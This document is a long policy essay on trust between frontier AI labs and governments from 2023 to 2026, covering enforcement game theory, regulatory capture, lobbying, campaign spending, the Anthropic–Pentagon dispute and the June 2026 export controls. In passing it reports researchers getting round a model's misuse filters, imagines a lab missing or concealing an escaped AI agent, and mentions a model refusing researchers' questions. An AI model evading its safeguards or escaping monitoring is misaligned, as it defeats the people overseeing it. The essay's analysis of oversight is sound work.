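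Unlike a student with 120 points, a frontier lab has investors and competitors, and its board is unlikely to skip a safety test because a regulator offended it. But individual engineers do the testing, and the hardest part of their work, such as following up an odd result that no rule mentions, is also the hardest to inspect. If inspections reward completed forms, engineers may spend less time on odd results.

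These findings favour legal duties that apply to every large developer. Labs are less likely to take such a duty as an accusation, because it resembles a minimum built into the rules. Token inspections are a poor choice because they can cause offence without finding much. Rules that also bind the government may help, for instance by requiring it to keep secrets and reply by a deadline. In one follow-up experiment, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides. Nobody has run such an experiment on AI companies, so the findings are a reason to design checks carefully but a poor argument against having them.

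### How a regulator and a firm come to cooperate

Two parties that don't trust each other can still learn to cooperate if they expect to meet again. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) modelled this with a company that pollutes the air and the agency that regulates it. He based the outcomes for mutual cooperation and mutual hostility loosely on two cases in California. In one, a manufacturer persuaded the agency that switching to a thicker oil would cut emissions more than the scubber the law required, and cost less. In the other, a firm fought the agency for years, then installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it badly.

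| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | Firm pays $2 million; pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; pollution falls by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; pollution falls by 75 tons |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict, regardless of what the other does. If they deal with each other only once, the firm therefore evades and the agency is strict, though both would do better by cooperating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

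Now suppose they meet twice and the agency plays tit-for-tat, which means it starts flexible and then copies the firm's last move. If the firm complies in both rounds, it pays $2 million each time, or $4 million in all. If it evades in both, it pays $1 million and then $3 million, also $4 million in all. Evading and then complying costs $5 million. The cheapest plan is to comply in the first round and evade in the second, which costs $3 million, because there is no third round in which the agency could respond.

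An agency that expects the firm to evade in the second round will be strict in that round, whatever happened in the first. The firm then gains nothing by complying early, so it evades from the start. Cooperation fails because both sides know which round is the last.

Cooperation can survive if neither side knows when the relationship will end. Let w be the chance that each round is followed by another. Complying every time costs the firm an expected 2/(1 − w) million dollars, while evading every time costs 1 + 3w/(1 − w) million. Compliance is cheaper once w exceeds one half. By the same reasoning, above that same threshold the agency does better to stay flexible with a firm that also plays tit-for-tat.

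A lab and a regulator can lose this incentive to cooperate if a new federal law is about to remove the regulator's powers. They can also lose it if the lab believes that its next model will decide the race with its rivals, because later dealings with officials would then hardly matter to the lab. Tit-for-tat works only if the regulator notices evasion, so a lab that can hide a skipped test has little reason to fear a response.

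Mistakes can end cooperation too. If an honest error looks like evasion, the agency gets strict, the firm retaliates, and each blames the other. Scholz therefore wants enforcement to be both vengeful and forgiving, so that a firm gets flexible treatment again once it resumes complying. He also notes that after a well-publicised disaster, agencies under public pressure may crack down on every firm, including those that had cooperated. An AI lab that expects this has less reason to volunteer bad news about its models.

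#### The pyramid of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite turned tit-for-tat into advice for regulators. They recommend that an agency have a pyramid of responses, with frequent, mild ones such as persuasion at the base and rare, severe ones at the top. The agency starts at the base, moves up if the firm does not cooperate, and comes back down when it does. They argue that an agency with more severe responses at the top is less likely to need them, because persuasion works better when both sides know what could follow.

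A regulator might start with a technical meeting with a frontier lab, then escalate to a formal request for documents, a published finding, a fine, and finally an order to withdraw the model. The EU's AI Office can take most of these steps. California has weaker sanctions under SB 53, which sets small penalties and gives the state no power to halt a release. Even a severe sanction does little if companies think politicians would never allow its use, and there are such doubts about Europe's powers over American firms.

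Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the firm fails to. SB 53 comes close to this but leaves out ratification. A California official can penalise a lab for breaking a weak framework but could not have rejected the framework beforehand.

*Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review on the blog Regulatory Frontlines, reports mixed evidence on how well the approach works. It warns that officials without training or guidance may treat firms inconsistently or play favourites. That risk is serious for an office with a handful of new staff and only a few companies to regulate, because one official's view of one executive could shape the office's whole relationship with a company.

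### Costly signals

A regulator deciding how lenient to be at first needs some idea of a lab's intentions. A costly signal is an act that reveals intent because a party without that intent would lose too much by doing it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how education can reveal workers' ability to employers. The cost has to differ between careful and careless labs, because a regulator cannot tell them apart by the cost alone if it is the same for both.

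Suppose officials' trust is worth $30 million to a lab because it brings lighter supervision. A blog post promising to put safety first costs almost nothing, so a careless lab will publish one too. The post may still be useful later if it makes a promise specific enough to check.

Letting an outside evaluator publish without the lab's approval is a much better signal that the lab is careful. A careful lab might expect to lose $5 million from embarrassment over minor faults, while a careless lab might expect to lose $80 million when the evaluator reports that it skipped its tests. If the benefit of agreeing is worth more than the first amount but less than the second, only the careful lab gains. The signal weakens if the lab chooses what the evaluator sees or can delay publication until after launch, because either condition reduces a careless lab's expected loss.

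A lab's support for a binding law is weak evidence that it can be trusted if the lab has little to lose, because the bill has no chance of passing, requires only what the lab already does, or would burden smaller rivals more. Support is stronger evidence when the lab backs a specific text before a close vote and the text would make the lab change its own conduct. A legislator should also check whether a trade association that the lab pays is lobbying against the same bill.

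Delaying a model is the hardest of these acts to interpret. If each week costs $10 million in lost sales, a six-week delay costs a careful lab and a careless one the same $60 million. That is twice what officials' trust is worth, so neither lab would delay just to impress them. A delay therefore suggests another reason: the lab may have wanted time to fix a danger, or the model may not have been ready. Officials can ask whether the lab could have launched on the original date, and which tests or repairs it completed in the extra weeks.

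Signals can also go out of date. An expensive act by a company with cautious founders is weaker evidence about the company after its leadership changes.

### Capture and useful closeness

A captured regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Bribery can cause this, but so can friendship, hope of a future job, or years of hearing only the industry's side. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the cooperation Scholz recommends increases the risk of capture.

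Closeness between officials and companies is useful when it gives officials information or produces better results for the public. The air got cleaner when the Californian agency let a company depart from the rule by accepting thicker oil instead of a scrubber, though a suspicious observer might have called that capture. Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish three forms of capture by their effects on welfare, and consider one of them beneficial. Outsiders need the agency's reasons and measurements to tell a sensible concession from a favour.

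#### The Boeing 737 MAX

For decades the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft, because they know the designs and the agency has too few engineers. Boeing staff did this for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development. Faulty sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

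In its 2020 final report, the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots. It also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's experts at Boeing's request. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did the delegated work reported undue pressure. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

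The FAA's overruling of its own experts to suit Boeing looks like regulatory capture. Boeing's concealment is a different failure, because even a regulator completely loyal to the public can be deceived. Delegation made the concealment easier, since fewer of the FAA's own people examined the design. Before the crashes, the safety record under the same system had been excellent, which made it hard to see how much the system depended on Boeing's candour.

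Congress kept delegation, but a law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individuals who do the delegated work and protects their contact with the agency. AI regulators could copy both measures for the auditors and assessors whom labs choose. But regulators would start from a weaker position, because the FAA had decades of engineering standards for judging aircraft.

#### People who change sides

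The most visible form of closeness in AI today is staff moving between organizations. Some contributors to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues left for Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, and two others joined Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work.

Studies of other agencies give mixed evidence on whether officials go easy on firms that might later hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. By contrast, Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness demonstrated their skill. The exceptions included lawyers who went to firms that defend clients against the agency. Officials may therefore be most tempted to be lenient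 when a future employer wants favours rather than expertise.

Agencies usually defend hiring former AI lab staff by saying that the expertise has few other sources. Without them, an agency would be less able to notice when a company misleads it, and Boeing's case shows how dangerous that can be. This is a good argument for hiring them, but it does not justify letting them keep shares in a lab or decide cases about a recent employer.

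Officials can also bring in a third party. Under what Ayres and Braithwaite call "tripartism", public-interest groups see the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and can bring a case if the regulator will not. California gives such groups none of these rights over labs' confidential filings. Full access would be risky where documents describe how to steal a model or make a weapon, but the state could clear a few outsiders to read them. Public-interest groups have funders and loyalties too, so the state should rotate them.

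### How trust recovers after a failure

Research on repairing trust distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity. A lab fails in competence if it misses an escaped agent because its monitoring is poor, and in integrity if it sees the escape and hides it.

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks, 2004) tested how apologies and denials affect trust after an accusation of incompetence or dishonesty. Participants watched a video of a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. Some heard that the accountant had not known the tax rules, and others that the accountant had broken them on purpose. The accountant either apologised or denied responsibility.

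An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but the reverse was true when it concerned integrity. The researchers' explanation is that people know even a skilled person sometimes fails, so they can believe an apology and a promise to improve. Many people assume that only a dishonest person cheats, so they take an admission of cheating as proof of dishonesty.

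This gives a guilty company an incentive to deny dishonesty, or to describe it as a mistake. But in the experiments, once evidence of guilt emerged, people trusted those who had apologised more than those who had denied it. Officials can therefore make denial riskier by investigating. When a lab blames a late report on messages that never reached the right manager, officials can use dated emails to check whether the cause was incompetence rather than dishonesty. The participants judged one stranger in a video, whereas legislators judge large companies over years, so the effects may differ in size.

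An organisation has more to repair than one person's reputation. Nicole Gillespie and Graham Dietz set out four stages in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009): an immediate response, a diagnosis of the causes, reforms, and an evaluation of whether the reforms worked. At each stage, the organisation has to prevent a repeat of the failure and show that it is now trustworthy. It needs new controls, because an apology without them does neither for long, and people outside the organisation have to know about those controls before trust can recover.

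Gillespie and Dietz built their theory from earlier research and did not test whether organisations that follow all four stages recover faster. They stress that the diagnosis must be accurate and examine the whole organisation, including its leadership, culture, incentives and procedures. After an agent escapes, a lab might correctly identify and fix a faulty network setting. But if engineers had also ignored alerts because managers rewarded them for finishing tests on time, they could ignore the next alert too. An outside evaluator could check for this a few months later by raising a false alarm and timing how long the staff take to stop the test.

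## Labs and lawmakers from 2023 to 2026

American legislators have dealt with the frontier labs since the spring of 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Since then the labs have asked for regulation, fought some of the bills that followed, helped fund election campaigns and, in Anthropic's case, sued the government. Legislators can learn more from this history than from a company's latest statement, because they can compare the regulation the company asked for in general terms with what it did when a particular bill neared a vote.

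### Altman's request for a licence

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would audit compliance. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether Altman was qualified to administer the rules himself.

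OpenAI risked little by making the offer, since no licensing bill was near a vote. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a licensing plan that September, but Congress did not pass it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, warned that large companies might shape the rules to keep small ones out.

In June 2023, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. This lobbying is compatible with Altman's 2023 Senate testimony in favour of licences, because someone can want licences for very powerful future models and still think the models of 2022 did not need heavy regulation. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", which is harder to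 reconcile with his 2023 testimony.

By then OpenAI had also put its new position in writing. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* compares the comments that three labs sent to the White House in March 2025. OpenAI offered to cooperate voluntarily with federal testing in return for protection from state laws on frontier-model security. Google also asked for federal law to override state law on frontier models. Anthropic wrote that developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks.

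An OpenAI employee defended the company's comments by saying it was writing for its audience. All lobbyists do this, but it means legislators cannot tell how much of a lab's testimony the lab would repeat to a different administration. The company may also have sincerely changed its mind as Chinese competitors caught up. Either way, anyone who had planned around the 2023 offer would have found it gone within two years.

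### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious test of whether the labs would accept binding rules. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Jefferson Public Radio, it would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a kill switch, and would have clarified their liability for harm.

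OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including one to remove the state's power to sue over poor precautions before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted many of them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

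Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it could hold back useful innovation.

Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had already written that Altman repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. OpenAI rejected this account and said it wanted federal rules. That position is reasonable, since AI models are used across state lines and national security agencies have information that California's government lacks. But OpenAI did not back a federal requirement for outside assessment until two years later, and in the meantime it asked the White House to keep testing voluntary.

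The opponents gained time, though they may have lost some goodwill. In September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, Newsom asked his agencies how the state could require outside evaluators and a kill switch. Wiener said his 2024 framework was still guiding policy.

### SB 53 and the subpoenas

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the kill switch and the liability rules and relied on disclosure. Technology companies lobbied over this bill too, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that their lobbying weakened it. One version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

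In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as meeting California's requirements if it had signed up to federal testing or the EU's code of practice. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, shortly before the final vote and after some of the stricter provisions had been removed. Anthropic gave up more by endorsing the bill than Altman had by testifying, which made its support more credible, though the bill mostly required what Anthropic already did.

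The Trump administration saw Anthropic's lobbying as self-serving. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). His theory was that a rich lab can afford compliance costs that would cripple a start-up. That argument fits SB 53 poorly, since the law's heaviest duties apply only to large developers. It would fit a licensing scheme like the one Altman proposed in 2023 better.

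On 10 October Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI. It demanded, among other things, his private communications about SB 53. NBC News found that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

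OpenAI said the reason was its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop the company from converting to a more conventional business. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were working with a competitor. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to align it with other rules.

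OpenAI's explanation accounts for some of its requests. A company that Musk is suing can reasonably ask whether he is paying the people who file briefs on his side. The explanation accounts less well for the demand for messages about a state bill, which had little to do with Musk's complaint. Calvin thought OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode did not seem great.

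For a small group, answering a subpoena can cost a large part of a year's budget. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said the subpoena had also made it impossible to get insurance. The group kept going, and four months later it brought its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Legislators depend on such groups to read the labs' published documents, so a lab that makes the groups' work more expensive, whatever its reason, weakens one of the few outside checks on its claims.

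### Campaign money

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million behind it. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.) The network wants light national rules for AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among its main backers. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the advocacy arm of Public First, a rival network that wants stricter oversight.

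The table uses the figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against Bores | $15 million for Bores |

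The win rates are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates who would have won anyway because they were running in safe seats. It spent an average of about $1.1 million per candidate, compared with $3.7 million for Public First.

Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an estimate that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million on this one. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, said Leading the Future was trying to intimidate lawmakers out of regulating AI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one in the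 race, which makes Bores's defeat harder to read as a success for that strategy. Bores thought the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

The AI industry's spending was less successful in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. Bot Mutiny reports that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still held $34 million. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. One of its largest late expenditures supported the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points.

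Brockman and his wife gave $50 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). He reportedly withdrew a further $25 million gift to Leading the Future's network in September. A legislator who hears OpenAI endorse audits may reasonably wonder how that fits with its president's donations, although those donations were personal.

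Anthropic's spending raises a problem too. Wiener, whose SB 53 regulates Anthropic, and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with help from Public First, which Anthropic helped fund. Both supported AI regulation before they received that help, which is presumably why they got it. But they will vote on bills that affect Anthropic, and their constituents can fairly ask them to show some independence from the company.

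### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Distrust has also run in the other direction. In 2026 two parts of the federal government decided, for quite different reasons, that they could not rely on Anthropic.

The first dispute concerned a military contract worth up to $200 million. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February 2026, Amodei (2026) refused to drop either exception in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, and that AI could combine scattered records, each harmless alone, into a full picture of anyone's life.

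The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in doing either thing, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. The department objected to a supplier having any say. Parnell said it would not let a company dictate operational decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic CEO says AI company 'cannot in good conscience accede'* (2026).

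Even if neither side wanted the uses in question, they disagreed partly because they meant different things by "surveillance." Amodei pointed out that the government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a promise to obey the law would not have ruled out the use that worried Anthropic. The Pentagon also had no way to know how a model trained to refuse certain tasks would behave during an operation.

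On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, labelled the company a supply chain risk, accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and gave the military six months to phase Claude out. No US company had received the label before. Within hours OpenAI had a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI had reportedly said it shared Anthropic's red lines, and Altman praised the department's respect for safety. Semafor reports that, after months of internal debate, OpenAI had earlier agreed to allow "all lawful uses" on another military platform.

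Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on four of five claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 |
| Law at issue | A military procurement statute | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Does the label require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge thought it did |
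| Main finding | The label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Claude might refuse tasks |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco called the designation "illegal and baseless". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes an internal memo in which the department raised Anthropic's risk level because the company had spoken to the press. Lin also found that the department had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works, and that the company could easily have corrected the mistake if asked.

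The appeals court's majority wrote that the question was what Anthropic does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court did not dispute that the company meant well. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that two past episodes persuaded the majority. At one agency, Claude had turned down questions from researchers, and in the other case Anthropic had said that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use.

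The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in military work, but the appeals court's ruling does not stop other agencies from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

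The majority's concern is reasonable for any buyer, since an army should know before a battle what its equipment will not do. But that is a good reason to test the model, write the limits into the contract or buy a different model. Judge Lin found that the government had gone much further than changing suppliers, and had done so because of what Anthropic said in public. Other labs will have noticed that a company suffered for stating its limits openly.

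### The export controls of June 2026

The immediate cause of the June export controls was a reported fault in a product. Some accounts instead attribute them to Anthropic's refusal to give the government unfettered access, and that earlier dispute probably contributed.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model, with filters meant to block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way round some of the filters. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about another matter, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary.

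The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. A letter in the early evening barred the company from giving any foreign national access without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and many of its staff are foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Each side gave its own version within a day.

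David Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks found this odd in a company that claimed to put safety first and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated like a cyberweapon. He denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking says the company was overconfident and would have avoided the order if it had paused access while it investigated.

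Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the fault as narrow. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and other public models could find the same flaws. The government had given only verbal evidence. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

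Both versions accept that officials wanted the model withdrawn and that Anthropic argued against this. They differ on whether the fault was serious. CAISI could have tested this by putting the same requests to Fable 5 and a rival model and announcing which gave more help. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of line with its contents. But Anthropic had shown her the report, and the government published nothing that would let others judge.

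Trust had been declining for weeks. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, but the company later told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that one was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it promptly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Anthropic had also spent months warning that Mythos was dangerous, so it should have expected officials who believed it to take a flaw in the filters seriously.

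The government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos again in late June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Access returned the next day (Bove, 2026). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for releasing future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the commerce secretary described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

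The episode worried people who had little sympathy for Anthropic. Altman, whose company had to limit its release of GPT-5.6 the same month, said he disliked the idea of the government picking his customers. Even Sacks, who had defended the order, warned two weeks later that restricting access to American models endangered the country's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the order's legal basis was very weak, because Congress never designed the powers behind it for software used over the internet.

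### Support for audits, and the quarrel over federal override

After the summer's hacking incidents, the labs offered more than they had before. On 15 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported the part of the federal FRONTIER Act that would require outside audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that this was the first time OpenAI had backed such a federal requirement, and that it supported only parts of the bill. Eighteen months earlier, Lehane had argued for voluntary testing.

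*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) collects other labs' proposals from the same weeks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested one in July, modelled on American stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. Musk wanted rival labs, including Chinese ones, to test each other's models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour unless someone can also make the company fix the problems they find.

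OpenAI and Anthropic had also backed Illinois's SB 315, which includes compulsory audits. Lawmakers passed the bill in May, before the worst of the incidents, so the companies' support was not simply damage control.

Critics have two explanations for this. One is that companies support laws they helped to write. SB 53 gives some support to that view, since it became easier for companies to accept as it went through the legislature. The other explanation is that the labs want a federal law mainly because it would displace state laws, which is known as preemption.

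Preemption, or whether federal law should override state law, has been the hardest question in American AI policy since July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from the president's budget bill. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, one of which became the FRONTIER Act (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Obernolte still hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

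Supporters of preemption say that a company cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents come from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter". Haworth said the June draft would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling", and the leaders of two unions called it a giveaway to the industry. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that the new duties would not be enforced without enough federal staff. NetChoice, a technology trade group, thought the audits threatened trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports these objections.

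Part of the industry attacked the bill as too strict, while activists attacked it as a gift to the industry. Both sides can be sincere, because the bill would replace state rules with federal ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much of the federal regulation survives amendment.

Anthropic has opposed attempts to override state laws, according to Tom's Hardware, while OpenAI and Google asked for an override in 2025. A legislator who wants to know whether a lab supports audits for their own sake could ask whether it would still support them in a bill that left state laws in place. A yes would be some evidence that it does. If the lab says no, she can still agree to override state laws in exchange for its support, knowing that the support depends on the override.

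### Slowing down, and the legal risk of agreeing to

In early September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to slow development of the most powerful models and give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Several industry leaders agreed with him. President Trump called the calls for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to AP.

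American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. If two car makers agreed to delay better engines, buyers would be stuck with worse cars, and the makers' good intentions would not be a defense. The subscribers say they are in the buyers' position. To win, they have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Similar statements from several executives are not enough, nor is the fact that each company slowed down for its own reasons. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would limit competition. The claim looks weak if the companies only called for a slowdown in public, but it would look much stronger if private messages showed them agreeing on dates.

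Even a weak lawsuit makes companies careful about what they discuss with each other. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help.

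Acting alone is legally safest for a company, and Anthropic did so on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

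The delay must have put Anthropic at some disadvantage, since rivals were training at full speed and the company was preparing to sell shares. That makes it a more convincing gesture than an endorsement, though smaller-scale research continues and outsiders cannot yet see what the company will do with the time. The delay may also achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

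The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A model that typically assigns the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of about 8, and better models score lower.

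A single number appeals to regulators because an outsider could measure it on a text the labs have never seen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures four days later and offered to collaborate. But he thought the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. The measure would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at a task without making it better at predicting text.

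OpenAI's proposal needs the kind of agreement that the subscribers say is illegal. If the labs adopted it privately, they would be promising each other not to sell a better product. A law setting the same limits would avoid this problem, and regulators could check whether the labs complied. Altman and Brockman have returned to something like the licence Altman described in 2023, but with the labs taking the agency's role.

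### What legislators and voters say now

Few legislators say outright whether they believe the labs. They show it in what they ask for.

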